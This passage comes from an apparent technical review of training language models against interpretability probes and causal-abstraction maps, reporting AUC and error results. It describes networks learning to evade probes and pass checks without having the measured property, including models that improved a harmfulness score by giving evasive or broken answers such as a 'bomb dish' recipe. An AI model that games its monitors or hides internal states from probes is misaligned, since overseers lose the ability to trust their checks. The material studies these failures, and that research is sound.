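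Updating the probe after every step worked much better. The researchers refitted it each time to the current activations on the same labelled texts, which kept its meaning tied to the labels. Harmfulness fell substantially, and the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. Training a new probe from scratch after every step had similar effects on harmfulness. Over 50 steps, the updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90 degrees, and the KL penalty on outputs did not prevent this.

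The main worry about such training is that it will teach a network to hide what the probe detects. To check for this, the researchers trained new linear probes on the finished models. The probes' AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for honesty, compared with 0.99 before. However, on the benchmark that measured the gain in honesty, probes had an AUC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it, so they were a weak check there.

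The models also changed in ways that nobody had specified. At the selected checkpoints, the models trained on harmfulness openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and many other answers were broken text. A goal model that predicted refusals would have been wrong, even though the safety score improved. Updating probes also carries the same risks as refitting a map after every update.

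### Maps that tolerate a shift

The methods above constrain the network. Felekis and colleagues instead choose the map so that its error stays small when the distribution of outside circumstances shifts. For a linear map with matrix T, they prove a limit on the worst-case squared error. For a single intervention, taking the root and dividing by the square root of the sample size gives

error after the shift ≤ error before it + ε_L‖T‖ + ε_H,

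where ε_L and ε_H are the sizes of the shifts in the low-level and high-level models, and the errors are root-mean-square values. This has the same form as the bound for one update, with ‖T‖ as the stretch factor. Choosing T to keep the right-hand side small discourages maps that magnify changes. The formula adds the shift directly to the variables' values, though, so it leaves out how a shift in one variable spreads to later ones.

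On images of coloured digits with heavy noise, an ordinary map, fitted without regard to shifts, had an error of 22,201, while a map fitted to tolerate a shift of the size the theory recommends had an error of 215. On data from battery manufacturing, the errors were 320 and 297, with a spread of about 150 across runs. But the tolerant map did slightly worse in the linear simulations when nothing shifted. When the researchers matched some interventions to the wrong counterparts in a simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, the ordinary map had an error of 306 and the tolerant one 459. A tolerant map with a different shift size reached 304, but the researchers picked that size based on its results.

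The method requires a linear map, a known translation of interventions and known causal graphs. The bound still applies if an update shifts the activations by no more than ε_L, but the method does not keep training within that limit.

### Passing the test without having the property

A network trained on the same test used to check it may learn to pass without having the property the test is meant to measure. The frozen probes are a clear example, as is the network whose IIA was 99.47% in training but 16.88% on new pictures.

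Interchange interventions are harder to satisfy in this way than probes, because they test what an activation does. A network that passes for every pair of inputs and every set of mapped variables has the causal structure in question under that map. But a network trained to pass can still fail on pairs left out of training, use neurons outside the map, or give a variable a different meaning from the one the developer intended.

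Held-out interventions can expose the first two problems, depending on what the developer holds out. A random sample of new pairs shows whether the network has merely memorised the training pairs, and Hoeffding's interval still applies to it. It doesn't show what happens with new combinations of digits, which is why the test pictures in that experiment were so informative. An even stricter test holds out whole kinds of intervention, as Gupta and colleagues did when they set components to their average or to zero.

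A held-out set loses its value if it influences training. A developer who scores 100 checkpoints on the same set and keeps the best one needs the 41,500 interventions that make all 100 intervals hold, rather than the 18,400 for a single interval. If the developer then adjusts the penalty because of a poor score, the next certificate requires new interventions.

No held-out set covers every combination of components, so the developer also uses tested interventions to predict the effects of untested ones. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, measured how well this works in a small artificial system with a known structure. As the number of tested pairs of components rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error for untested interventions fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The predictions identified components that could replace each other, but did not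 reliably identify pairs that had a special effect only in combination.
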